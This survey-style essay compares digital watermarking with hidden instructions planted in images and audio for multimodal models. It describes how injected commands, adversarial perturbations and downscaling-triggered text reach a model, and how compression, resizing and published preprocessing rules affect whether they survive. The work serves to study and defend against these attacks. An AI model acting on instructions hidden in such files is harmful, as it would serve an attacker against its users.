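# Whether watermark robustness predicts which hidden instructions survive compression and resizing in multimodal models

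## Watermarks, adversarial perturbations and injected instructions

Digital watermarking hides a message in an image, recording or video so that people do not notice it but a matching program can read it. Copyright holders have long used it to trace illegal copies. Companies that build generative AI now use it to label what their systems produce, and Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). Because websites compress marked files, phones resize them and people crop them, watermark researchers have measured for decades which faint signals survive these changes.

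An attacker can also hide a signal in an image or recording. Several research groups have altered such files so that a multimodal model, which takes in images or sound as well as text, treats something in them as an instruction. Software often compresses or resizes these files before the model receives them, as it does with watermarked files. Even so, watermark robustness may not predict which hidden instructions survive, because a watermark has a detector built to find it, while a hidden instruction has to work on a model that nobody trained to look for it.

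### How a watermark works

A watermarking system consists of an embedder and a detector. The embedder takes an image and a payload (a string of bits, such as an identifier) and returns an image that looks the same. The detector later takes a copy of that image, usually without the original for comparison, and either decides whether a mark is present (a zero-bit watermark) or reads the bits back (a multi-bit watermark). *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes one of the simplest versions, in which the embedder adds a fixed random pattern to the pixels and the detector checks how strongly the image correlates with that pattern.

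Most recent systems use two neural networks trained together. In slightly simplified notation, Gowal and colleagues look for the embedder *f* and detector *g* that solve

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(x, f(x,c)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the image, *c* the payload, and *τ* a transformation drawn at random from a list of everyday ones such as compression or cropping. The loss *ℓ* penalises errors in the recovered payload, and *d* measures how different the marked image looks. The formula captures the field's trade-off between robustness, imperceptibility and capacity. A harsher list of transformations requires more robustness, a smaller *ε* requires more imperceptibility, and a longer *c* requires more capacity. Improving one usually makes the others worse. The formula averages over transformations, and Gowal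 and colleagues write that a version that holds against the worst transformation an attacker could pick is largely an unsolved problem.

The effects of each kind of processing show why the three goals conflict. JPEG and other lossy codecs save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that an invisible mark is easiest to hide in that same detail. A mark that has to survive compression must therefore be stronger, which makes it easier to see. Resizing and cropping can move the signal without weakening it, so that it is no longer where the detector checks for it.

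The number of bits a watermark carries affects its robustness because all the bits share one image. For one family of watermarks, *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) derives the chance of reading a bit correctly as Φ(*s*√(*L*/*M*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *M* the number of bits, *L* the number of dimensions available to hold them, and *s* a term for the strength of the mark and the damage it has taken. Quadrupling the number of bits halves the quantity inside the brackets, so a bit that was read correctly 98% of the time would be read correctly about 85% of the time.

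Better design can still ease the conflict. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 watermarking methods and found that several recent ones carry more bits than older ones at equal or better image quality. Robustness did not increase along with capacity, and a method with a 1,024-bit payload was no more robust than methods with far smaller payloads.

### Measuring a watermark

Bit accuracy is the percentage of payload bits that the detector reads correctly after a transformation. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 50% means the payload is lost. Some papers instead report the bit error rate, which is 100% minus the bit accuracy. Bit accuracy ignores payload length, which makes it a poor way to compare systems. *Video Seal* (2024) treats 90% accuracy on 64 bits as roughly equivalent to 80% on 128 bits.

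Nor does bit accuracy settle whether a mark is there. For that a verifier needs a threshold. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, accept a match when at least *k* of *n* bits agree with the payload they expect. If the bits decoded from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, the chance of a false match is

$$P(k,n)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}$$

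A watermark counts as found when at least *k* of its bits match, where *k* is the smallest number that keeps the chance of matching by luck at or below one in a million. For a 100-bit payload, *k* is 74, so the watermark still counts as found with up to 26 bits wrong. A 16-bit payload can never pass this test, because even a perfect match happens by luck about once in 65,000 tries.

A watermark detector can be measured by its true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of marked files that the detector recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked files that it flags by mistake. A looser threshold raises both, so researchers fix the false positive rate before measuring the true positive rate. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) sets the false positive rate at one image in a million, on the argument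 that a modest guarantee across all attacks is worth far more than an extremely strong one that holds for only a few. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) prefers this measure to bit accuracy because a detector with high bit accuracy can still produce too many false positives.

Researchers differ on how to obtain the false positive rate. Abud and colleagues calculate it from the length of the message, again on the coin-toss assumption. Gowal and colleagues consider such calculations misleading and count false alarms on large sets of real images. The rate also depends on the decision rule. When Kazempourradi and colleagues used the TrustMark watermark's own error-correcting detector, it flagged 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant.

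Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the usual measure of how imperceptible a change to an image is. It compares the largest possible pixel value with the average size of the change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB), so a higher PSNR means a fainter change. For pixel values from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 levels per pixel, and 52 dB to well under one. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) reports that when the same 30-bit payload was embedded at 32, 40 and 52 dB, the fainter marks were less robust and gave more decoding errors.

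PSNR, though, averages error over the whole image, so it can miss flaws that people notice. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that watermark residue often forms patterns that stand out in flat areas such as a clear sky. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR only with "extreme caution", mostly to compare versions of their system, and have human raters judge visibility.

For sound, the counterpart is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the recording with the power of whatever has been added to it. At 20 dB the recording is a hundred times as powerful as the addition, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the addition is a hundred times as powerful as the recording. Papers use SNR to describe either how faint a watermark or perturbation is or how much noise a researcher added afterwards to test it, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a study of how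 reliably models answer questions about damaged recordings, uses SNR in the testing sense, with values from 20 down to −20 dB. At −20 dB, the study sets refusal as the target response.

### Perturbations and instructions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model produce an output the attacker wants. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, changing a few pixels makes a classifier label a handwritten 5 as an 8. The change has no meaning for a person and works because of how that model turns pixels into a decision.

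An injected instruction is text or a signal in untrusted content that a model treats as a command. Planting one is called prompt injection, and it is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the content it processes through the same input. The injected instruction can be in the prompt or a document the user supplies (direct injection), or in a web page, email or image that the model encounters while doing another task (indirect injection).

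*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, lists evasion, which includes adversarial perturbations, under attacks on predictive AI and indirect prompt injection under attacks on generative AI. A perturbation that carries an instruction to a multimodal model combines the method of evasion with the aim of prompt injection.

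Instructions reach a model through an image in three quite different ways.

- **Readable text.** The image contains letters. NVIDIA gives a harmless example in which a person wears a T-shirt printed with a line of code, and the model responds by writing the program. Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, study lettering so faint that a viewer would probably miss it, but these are still letters, and anyone who knew where to look could in principle read them.
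- **A perturbation that people cannot read.** The image contains no letters at any magnification, only small computed changes that push the model towards the attacker's output.
- **Text that appears only after resizing.** The uploaded file shows no message, and the text forms when software shrinks the image for the model, as NHIMG's *Multimodal prompt injection turns images into AI tool abuse* describes.

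Injected instructions in audio can be spoken, like readable text in an image, or carried by changes to the waveform that listeners do not recognise as a message, like an unreadable perturbation. *AnchorPrompt* reuses recordings in which a synthesized voice speaks a wrong answer in the middle of the clip. This is a borderline case because the voice asserts something rather than giving an order, but the route into the model is the same. For the second kind, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) defines auditory prompt injection as adversarial audio that embeds hidden instructions and makes the model ignore what the user intended.

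Studies of all these attacks report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. It looks like the counterpart of a watermark's detection rate, but it is much less standard because each study decides what counts as success and who judges it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and both measure it validly, and that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. A common reason is that studies allow different numbers of tries. If a single attempt works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker allowed eight tries succeeds at least once in 83% of cases, so one paper could report 20% and another 83% for the same attack on the same model.

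### Survival, reading and acting

For an injection to succeed, three things have to happen in turn. The signal must survive the preprocessing pipeline, the steps that turn an uploaded file into the numbers a model receives. The model must read the signal. Then it must act on it. As a product of probabilities:

P(success) = P(survives) × P(reads, given survival) × P(acts, given reading)

Watermark tests bear only on the survival factor in this product. A watermark detector also reads a signal, but its designers trained it for that exact signal, and it never has to follow an instruction.

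The other two factors can outweigh survival. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed commands in documents, turned the documents into page images, and asked three models separately to transcribe the command, to identify what it requested, and to answer an ordinary question about the page. When the command asked for an extra line after the answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed it 91% of the time and carried it out 38% of the time. GPT-5-nano transcribed it 52% of the time and never carried it out. The letters had plainly survived, although someone who saw only GPT-5-nano's success rate of zero might have concluded otherwise.

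Whether a model acts on an instruction in an image also depends on factors outside the image. Gemini carried out every command when the user gave permission for the operation, although the pages were identical. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one inside an image, and the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often. Turning the untrusted text into speech had a similar protective effect. Each model readily obeyed an image instruction when it was the only one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction training that uses mostly text, and they shrank it by training a model on harmless instructions in images. A file that fails against one version of a model may therefore succeed against the next, even through the same pipeline.

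The division into survival, reading and acting is clearer for text than for perturbations. Even with text, reading is hard to measure. In one condition of Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B was asked to transcribe the text but obeyed the command in 89 of 90 cases, which scores as a failure to read. With a perturbation, there may be nothing to transcribe. "Reading" then means only that the altered input changes the model's internal state as the attacker intended, which can be hard to distinguish from acting. Survival is also a matter of degree, since compression may leave part of the signal. A fall in attack success after compression is therefore good evidence about survival only when the same model, under the same prompt, followed the uncompressed version.

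### The reversal of roles

In watermarking, the defender hides the signal and wants it to last, and the attacker wants it gone. In an injection the attacker hides the signal and the defender wants it gone. Someone who strips a watermark is therefore doing the same job as someone who cleans an image before a model sees it: both try to destroy a faint signal and leave the picture usable. A result that a watermark engineer records as a failure is, to the other field, a defence that might work. (This pairing differs from the formal comparison by Quiring and colleagues, which matches attacker with attacker.)

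In their benchmark, Abud and colleagues attack watermarks with purification methods that other researchers built to remove adversarial perturbations from a model's input. One of these methods, DiffPure, did relatively little damage to the watermarks, which Abud and colleagues take as a sign that the ability to remove perturbations does not carry over directly to watermarks. Another, DISCO, was much more effective.

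Someone removing a watermark usually knows the image has one and needs the result to look good to people. Someone defending a model against hidden instructions seldom knows which uploads contain them and so has to treat every upload, but can accept a worse-looking image as long as the model still answers correctly.

Bistroń and Piotrowski distinguish ordinary processing from targeted attacks, which also helps match watermark tests to the ways hidden instructions are disrupted. A pipeline that compresses or resizes every upload is ordinary processing, so the closest watermark test is one that uses routine JPEG compression or scaling. A deliberate defence against hidden instructions is closer to an attack designed to erase watermarks.

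### What "predict" could mean

The claim that watermark results predict the fate of hidden instructions covers at least three separate claims:

- **Ranking:** the transformations that do the most damage to watermarks also do the most damage to injected signals.
- **Properties:** the features that help a watermark to survive, such as greater strength or a place in coarse detail instead of fine, also help an injected signal.
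- **Removal:** the processing that erases one also erases the other.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. If compression damages both kinds of signal more than blurring does, the ranking carries over. But a given level of compression might wipe out a perturbation and leave 80 of a watermark's 100 bits readable, which is easily enough to detect the watermark. The claim about removal would then fail. The claim about properties could fail because an attacker has to choose a signal that changes a particular model's output, and the features that do so may not be the ones that survive processing. The ranking fails completely for text that appears only after resizing, because the resizing produces the message.

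The claim that compression removes hidden instructions matters most in practice. A developer who relies on recompressing every upload to remove them needs the claim to hold at the compression level in use, including for signals that an attacker may have designed to survive that compression.

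## What happens to an image or a recording before the model sees it

A preprocessing pipeline decodes the uploaded file, often resizes the image or resamples the audio, and passes the result to the model. Several of these steps discard information. A watermark or hidden instruction that lies entirely in the discarded information cannot affect the model.

### From an image file to numbers

Software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels. A PNG file gives back exactly the pixels that its creator saved, but a JPEG file gives back an approximation, because JPEG encoding discards some detail.

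A JPEG encoder converts an image's red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually stores the colour channels at half the width and height, since people see fine colour detail poorly. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is called a coefficient.

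Most of the loss comes in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and keeps only the nearest whole number, which the decoder later multiplies by the same step size. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 45 becomes 3 in the file and 48 after decoding. A faint signal that raised the coefficient from 45 to 48 would be lost, because the file would still contain a 3. But if the signal raised a coefficient from 39 to 42, the decoded value would rise from 32 to 48, turning a change of 3 into a change of 16. Quantisation therefore erases most small changes and enlarges a few. Fine patterns lose the most, because nearly all their coefficients round to zero. Most are already close to zero, and encoders tend to use larger steps for them.

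After decoding, the software converts the pixels to the model's input format, normally three colour channels. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending images to its Claude models, says that Claude uses only the first frame of an animation and receives none of the file's metadata. An instruction in a metadata caption field would therefore not reach Claude with the image.

The software then resizes the image if it is too large and splits it into small squares called patches. The model handles each patch roughly as it handles a piece of a word. Some older models split the image into larger tiles first. Splitting discards no image data, and the model also receives the layout of the patches. For example, in vLLM, open-source software for running models, the code for Kimi K3 puts the patches of all images into one list and records each image's grid size alongside it.

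Normalisation comes last and loses practically no information. A common version rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1, so a change of four levels becomes a change of about 0.03.

### What resizing discards

To shrink an image, software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. This is called interpolation, and the set of weights is called the filter. Bilinear filters use a small neighbourhood, while bicubic and Lanczos filters use wider ones and give some pixels negative weights.

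The simplest case is a row of four pixels, all with the value 100, that software shrinks to two by averaging neighbouring pairs. Someone has added a faint pattern to the row beforehand:

| Added pattern | Row before shrinking | Row after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 104, 96, 104, 96 | 100, 100 |
| +4, +4, −4, −4 | 104, 104, 96, 96 | 104, 96 |
| +4, −4, −4, +4 | 104, 96, 96, 104 | 100, 100 |

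Averaging removes the fine pattern in the top row of the table but leaves the coarser one in the middle row at full strength. All three patterns have the same PSNR, about 36 dB, because each changes every pixel by four levels. A measure of how faint a change is, such as PSNR, therefore cannot predict whether the change will survive.

The bottom row shows the same coarse pattern shifted by one pixel, and this time the averaging removes it. Whether a pattern survives this kind of averaging depends on its position as well as its coarseness, so cropping one column from the edge of an image can change the result.

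The result also depends on the filter. Software that shrinks the row by keeping every second pixel, without averaging, would turn the fine pattern into 104, 104, a uniform brightening that was not in the original. This effect, in which detail too fine for the new grid reappears as something coarser, is called aliasing. Some attackers use it to make text appear only after downscaling.

### Different images, identical inputs

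Filters in real models can also cancel a difference exactly. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ visibly at full size but reach a model as bit-identical numbers. In one pair, based on a picture from a mathematics test set, one version has three marks and the other has two, so the correct answer to how many marks there are depends on the version. After software halves the width and height, the two versions are identical.

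Two different images can shrink to the same output because common image software stores its filter weights as whole numbers. Before the final rounding, each output pixel is an exact sum of input pixels multiplied by those weights. Shrinking leaves fewer pixels than the original had, so some differences between images must cancel in every output pixel, as +4 and −4 do when pixels are averaged in pairs. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that such differences exist for every resize of this type if the image is wide enough. But an 8-bit pixel can change by at most 255 levels, and for some filters and sizes every difference that cancels requires a larger change.

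The researchers derived a criterion that needs only the resize settings, not access to the model. They applied it to 20 configurations, all with bicubic filters, and it settled every case. The 17 that shrink the image by a whole-number ratio allowed such pairs under the researchers' construction, and the other 3 did not. Whether a configuration allows such pairs can also depend on the filter. Away from the image's edges, a Lanczos filter at a ratio of two would require a change of at least 63,150 levels, which is impossible. But no filter they tested ruled out the pairs at every ratio.

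They then checked the predictions on the preprocessing of three open models. All 45 pairs produced identical inputs, and none of the 147 controls did. They also compared the model's decision scores for 18 of the pairs, and the two images in each pair had identical scores.

If resizing or compression turns two images into the same numbers, no model can tell them apart, because it computes the probability of every answer from those numbers. When the correct answers differ, the model's accuracy averaged over the pair is at most 50%. Longer reasoning or an instruction to look again does not help, because the model still works from the same numbers. It can guess at missing detail from the context, but it has no basis for guessing differently for each image. The model needs new input to tell them apart, such as a close-up that the system crops from the original file. The close-up may bring back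 a signal that the first resize removed.

The proof requires the two inputs to be identical. Cakiroglu and colleagues show that if they differ at all, some reader could tell them apart perfectly, although a given model might not. Neither a watermark detector nor a model can recover a signal that resizing cancels completely, but if a trace remains, the detector may find it even when the model doesn't react. A detector can also examine the upload before it is resized, and a watermark found there is no evidence that the mark reached the model.

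These pairs are demonstrations and provide little evidence of how often ordinary images lose important detail. Ordinary images rarely have a size that gives a whole-number ratio. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size and obtained 48 pairs, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of them. The construction also cannot be used when a system passes an image on at its original size, as several current models do for many uploads.

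### Image sizes in current models

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact sizing rule for Claude. The software picks the largest size that keeps the image's proportions and meets limits on the longer side and on the number of 28-pixel patches. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches. For other models, both limits are 1,568. The patch limit decides the size of nearly all photos and screenshots. A scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels is within the length limit but needs 2,145 patches, so a model with the lower limits receives it at 924 × 1307. The software then adds blank padding at the right and bottom to fill the last patches.

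Developers can tell Anthropic's service to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. Anthropic offers this option because a model that works from a shrunken screenshot may return the wrong coordinates for a click. The option also guarantees that Anthropic does not change the image's contents by resizing it. The service always rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools.

OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail for images. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects any image that would still need more than 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The "high" setting shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches, and "low" fits them within 512 × 512 pixels. On GPT-5.4, however, "low" allows more patches than "high". For older models such as GPT-4.1 at high detail, the service fits the image within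 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels if it is longer than that, and counts the 512-pixel tiles needed to cover the result.

The detail setting can determine whether an image reaches the model unchanged, shrunk or not at all. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 pixel image exceeds GPT-5.6's patch limit at original detail but fits at high detail because the service shrinks it.

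Applied to an ordinary screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels, the published rules give quite different results:

| Model and setting | Size after resizing |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080 (unchanged) |
| Other Claude models | 1456 × 819 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default or "high" | 1920 × 1080 (unchanged) |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 |
| GPT-4.1, "high" | 1365 × 768 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | No pixel size published |

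An experiment on an older model that shrinks every screenshot may therefore say little about a newer one that leaves the same screenshot alone.

Google publishes the number of tokens, the units into which a model divides its input, that its Gemini models use for an image. Google's *Media resolution* lists about 1,120 tokens per image by default for Gemini 3 and 4, with settings from 280 to 2,240, but does not give pixel equivalents. Google's *Image understanding* still says that the software cuts larger images into tiles of 768 × 768 pixels, each using 258 tokens. Google Cloud's *Image understanding* lists 258 tokens per image for models before Gemini 3. It states that a variable-length method has since replaced the older method, Pan and Scan, but does not explain how the new method resizes or divides an image.

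Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally come with public preprocessing code. Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, which prepares images for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, accepts between 65,536 and 16,777,216 pixels by default and enlarges anything smaller, whereas OpenAI's rules never enlarge an image. Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter* specifies a bicubic filter with antialiasing for video frames, which averages over a wider area the more a frame is shrunk.

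The code for a related model, Qwen3-Omni, resizes an image twice, once when it loads the file and again before it makes patches. In MaxText, an open-source library that reproduces these steps, the comment above the function describes the resize as bilinear, but the code uses bicubic, which is why code is better evidence than a description of it. MaxText also requires both sides of the resized image to be multiples of a fixed number, so even an image well within the size limits can be resized slightly, which recomputes its pixels.

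Kimi K3 handles images at or near their original resolution. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a third-party copy of the model's image encoder, lists a patch size of 14 × 14 pixels and a maximum image size of about 3584 × 3584 pixels. The encoder later merges patches in groups of four, so the language model receives fewer tokens than there are patches.

In these guides, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not name the interpolation filter their servers use. Anthropic publishes code that computes the final size and suggests that developers who resize images themselves use a library such as Pillow, but neither identifies the filter on its own servers. An outsider can often work out the dimensions of the image a commercial model receives, but not its exact pixel values. The criterion of Cakiroglu and colleagues requires both the ratio and the filter, so published dimensions alone are not enough to apply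 it.

The guides also cover only what happens after a file reaches the company's own interface. By then, a phone, website or application may already have compressed or resized it. Anthropic recommends that developers shrink large images before sending them, and warns that JPEG compression can harm the model's performance, especially when repeated. Two applications built on the same model can therefore give it different versions of the same picture.

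### From a recording to numbers

Recordings often go through lossy compression before they reach the model's software. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes how messaging apps re-encode voice notes with the Opus codec, internet calls use Opus or the older telephone format G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. A file uploaded directly to a model's interface may skip this compression.

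MP3, AAC and the music mode of Opus work on the same principle as JPEG. The encoder divides the sound into short stretches, describes each as a mixture of frequencies and rounds their strengths. It rounds most coarsely where people are least likely to notice, for instance when a loud tone drowns out a quieter one of similar pitch. At low bitrates, encoders may drop the highest frequencies. The much simpler G.711 takes 8,000 samples a second and stores each in 8 bits, with finer steps for quiet samples than for loud ones.

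The model's software then usually mixes the recording down to one channel by averaging left and right. As with the pixel pairs, a sound that is +4 on the left and −4 on the right cancels out, while one that is +4 on both sides stays at +4.

The next step is resampling. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sample rate, the number of samples per second. CD audio has a sample rate of 44,100 (44.1 kHz), so it can represent frequencies up to about 22 kHz. After conversion to 16 kHz, the rate of the models that Roh and colleagues studied, the limit is 8 kHz. A good resampler first filters out everything above the new limit. Without that filter, the higher frequencies would appear as lower-frequency sounds that were not in the original, the audio form of the aliasing in the pixel example.

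Many audio models then convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The software typically measures overlapping windows of a few hundredths of a second and groups the higher frequencies into wider bands, roughly as human hearing does. This spectrogram leaves out the phase of the waves, meaning where each one is in its cycle. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a recording changes the waveform but not the spectrogram. Differences within a single band can disappear too.

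Other systems use tokens from a neural codec. EnCodec, the focus of Roh and colleagues' paper, has an encoder network that turns 24 kHz audio into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). It replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed codebook, then encodes the remaining difference with further codebooks. This is again a form of rounding, so a small change to the audio may leave the tokens unchanged. But a change that moves a vector closer to a different entry can have a larger effect than its size suggests.

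### Audio in current models

For live conversations, OpenAI accepts either uncompressed audio at 24 kHz or either variant of G.711. OpenAI says the uncompressed format defaults to 16-bit mono. Developers can turn on a noise-reduction filter that runs before the audio reaches the model, with one version for headsets and another for distant microphones. The filter is off by default, so two products built on the same model may treat the same faint sound differently.

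The model takes in audio directly, while a separate system produces the transcript, which OpenAI's documentation describes as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". A clean transcript therefore doesn't prove that the model received no hidden instructions.

Google's *Audio understanding* says that Gemini combines all channels into one and that audio is "Downsampled to 16 Kbps". This is hard to interpret because downsampling changes the number of samples, whereas kilobits per second measure the amount of data. In *About gemini audio input*, a thread on Google's developer forum about Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user woodstick asked whether the figure meant 8-bit samples at 2 kHz, which would come to 16 kilobits per second. The reply confirmed the single channel but did not settle the bit depth or sample rate.

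The *Gemini.Live.Audio* documentation for gemini_ex, a third-party programming library, gives 16-bit mono audio at 16 kHz for Gemini's separate live conversation interface. That is 256 kilobits a second, 16 times the published figure, but it does not establish how Google processes uploaded files. Google's published token rate is also inconsistent, at 32 tokens per second of audio on one page and 25 on another.

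Audio sampled at 16 kHz retains frequencies up to 8 kHz, which covers most of the detail in speech, while audio sampled at 2 kHz would lose everything above 1 kHz. Without knowing Gemini's sample rate, an outsider cannot work out which faint signals in an uploaded recording reach the model, and has to test it instead.

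## What theory says the two kinds of signal share

A watermark detector and a multimodal model both compute a decision from the numbers in a file, so some of the same mathematics applies to both. This shared mathematics gives a few good reasons to expect watermark results to predict which hidden instructions survive, but each reason depends on conditions that hidden instructions may not meet.

### Crossing a decision boundary

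Quiring and colleagues treat an image or recording as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the file. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. A watermark detector also divides the space, into marked and unmarked files. Fooling a classifier and removing a watermark then become the same search for the smallest change *t* that crosses a boundary:

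$$\text{Evasion:}\quad \min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+t)=y^{*}$$

$$\text{Watermark removal:}\quad \min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}+t)=y^{-}$$

Here *d* measures the size of the change and *f* is the classifier or detector. In the first line, *x* is an ordinary input and *y*\* is the label the attacker wants. In the second, *x̃* is a marked file and *y*⁻ is the answer "no watermark".

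The comparison is useful for black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only a system's answers, because a search method that relies on those answers alone can work on either kind of system. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, a method from watermarking, uses only yes-or-no answers, so it also applies to classifiers. It is guaranteed to find the smallest change only when the decision boundary is convex. Defences can move between the fields for the same reason, and Quiring and colleagues tested one in each direction.

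Although the two systems share a formula, the same change may not work on both. Quiring and colleagues stress that the boundary "does not need to be the same". Neither line includes compression or resizing. The comparison is also between the two attackers, but predicting survival requires comparing the two people who hide a signal.

Embedding a watermark also fits the formula, since it moves an unmarked image across the detector's boundary to the marked side. But the smallest change that crosses the boundary leaves the image right next to it, where slight processing can push the image back. Watermark designers go well past the boundary to leave a margin, so the formula suggests that a minimal perturbation will be more fragile than a watermark. An attacker who accepts a larger change can also have a margin, and whether the hidden instruction survives then depends on how quickly processing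 reduces that margin.

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every classification task they consider allows at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every defender with comparable resources. Their watermark is a hidden behaviour that an owner plants in a model, so that its errors on special inputs reveal where the model came from. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a mark in an image survives compression.

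### How a detector finds a faint mark

The simple watermark that adds a random pattern to an image is an example of spread-spectrum watermarking, which spreads a mark thinly over many pixels or audio values. To measure the correlation, the detector multiplies the file by the pattern, value by value, and adds up the results. *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation* (2019) separates this sum into three parts:

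$$\langle y,w\rangle = \eta\lVert w\rVert^2 + \langle x,w\rangle + \langle n,w\rangle$$

Here *y* is the file the detector receives, *w* the pattern, *η* the strength of the mark, *x* the original recording and *n* any noise added afterward. The first part comes from the mark, and the other two are interference.

The same sum works for images. Suppose the pattern consists of random +1s and −1s. Every pixel then adds *η* to the first part, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels *N*. The picture's own values enter the sum with random signs and mostly cancel, so their total typically grows only with √*N*. Dividing the mark's part by the typical size of this interference gives a detection score:

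$$\text{score} = \frac{\eta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the picture's pixel values. A mark of amplitude 1 over 10,000 pixels, in a picture with a standard deviation of 20, has a score of 1 × 100 / 20 = 5. The detector finds it even though the picture varies 20 times as much as the mark. If processing keeps 60% of the mark and leaves the picture's variation unchanged, the score falls to 3.

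These are average scores. Individual results vary around them with a standard deviation of about 1, and unmarked images vary around 0 in the same way. A false positive rate of one in a million therefore requires a threshold of about 4.75, which gives these chances of detection:

| Pixels | Share of mark left | Average score | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 3 | 4% |
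| 40,000 | 100% | 10 | Practically 100% |
| 40,000 | 60% | 6 | 89% |

The same processing nearly always prevents detection of the mark in the smaller image but seldom does in the larger one, although the mark is equally faint in both, with a PSNR of 48 dB. Whether a signal can still be read therefore depends on both how much of it survives and how much the system reading it needs.

The calculation assumes that the pattern still lines up with the pixels. Shifting the image by one pixel drops the average score to about zero, even though the whole mark is still there. The calculation also ignores interference between bits. Le Guelvouit and Pateux (2008) point out in *Wide spread spectrum watermarking with side information and interference cancellation* that when a mark carries several bits, their patterns can interfere and cause errors even in an unprocessed file.

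A similar sum describes how a small perturbation affects a model. If the perturbation *t* is small enough, the model's score for a given output changes by roughly ⟨*t*, *g*⟩, where *g* is the score's sensitivity to each pixel. Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large effect, as they do in a watermark detector. If processing keeps 60% of the part of *t* that lines up with *g*, about 60% of the effect remains.

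A watermark designer chooses the pattern *w* and can put it wherever it is most likely to last. As Kazempourradi and colleagues recount, early spread-spectrum watermarks used the components that matter most to how an image looks, so that nobody could remove the mark without damaging the image. An attacker has to work with *g*, which depends on the model's training and on the image. If the model is most sensitive to fine detail, compression could leave 60% of a watermark but only 10% of a perturbation's effect. The approximation also becomes less accurate for larger changes and for long answers, in which each word depends on the words before it.

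### Optimisation through simulated distortions

The best theoretical reason to expect watermark robustness to predict which hidden instructions survive is that developers optimise watermarks and some perturbations in much the same way. Developers usually train a watermark's embedder and detector together on distorted images, an approach that Bistroń and Piotrowski trace to a system called HiDDeN. The embedder learns to put the mark where the distortions damage it least.

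*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the same principle to adversarial perturbations. Earlier perturbations often stopped working when the camera's angle or viewpoint changed. The paper's method, Expectation Over Transformation, optimises a perturbation to work on average across a chosen set of transformations while limiting how much the image appears to change. If watermarks and perturbations are both optimised with compression among the transformations, both optimisations should favour signals that compression keeps.

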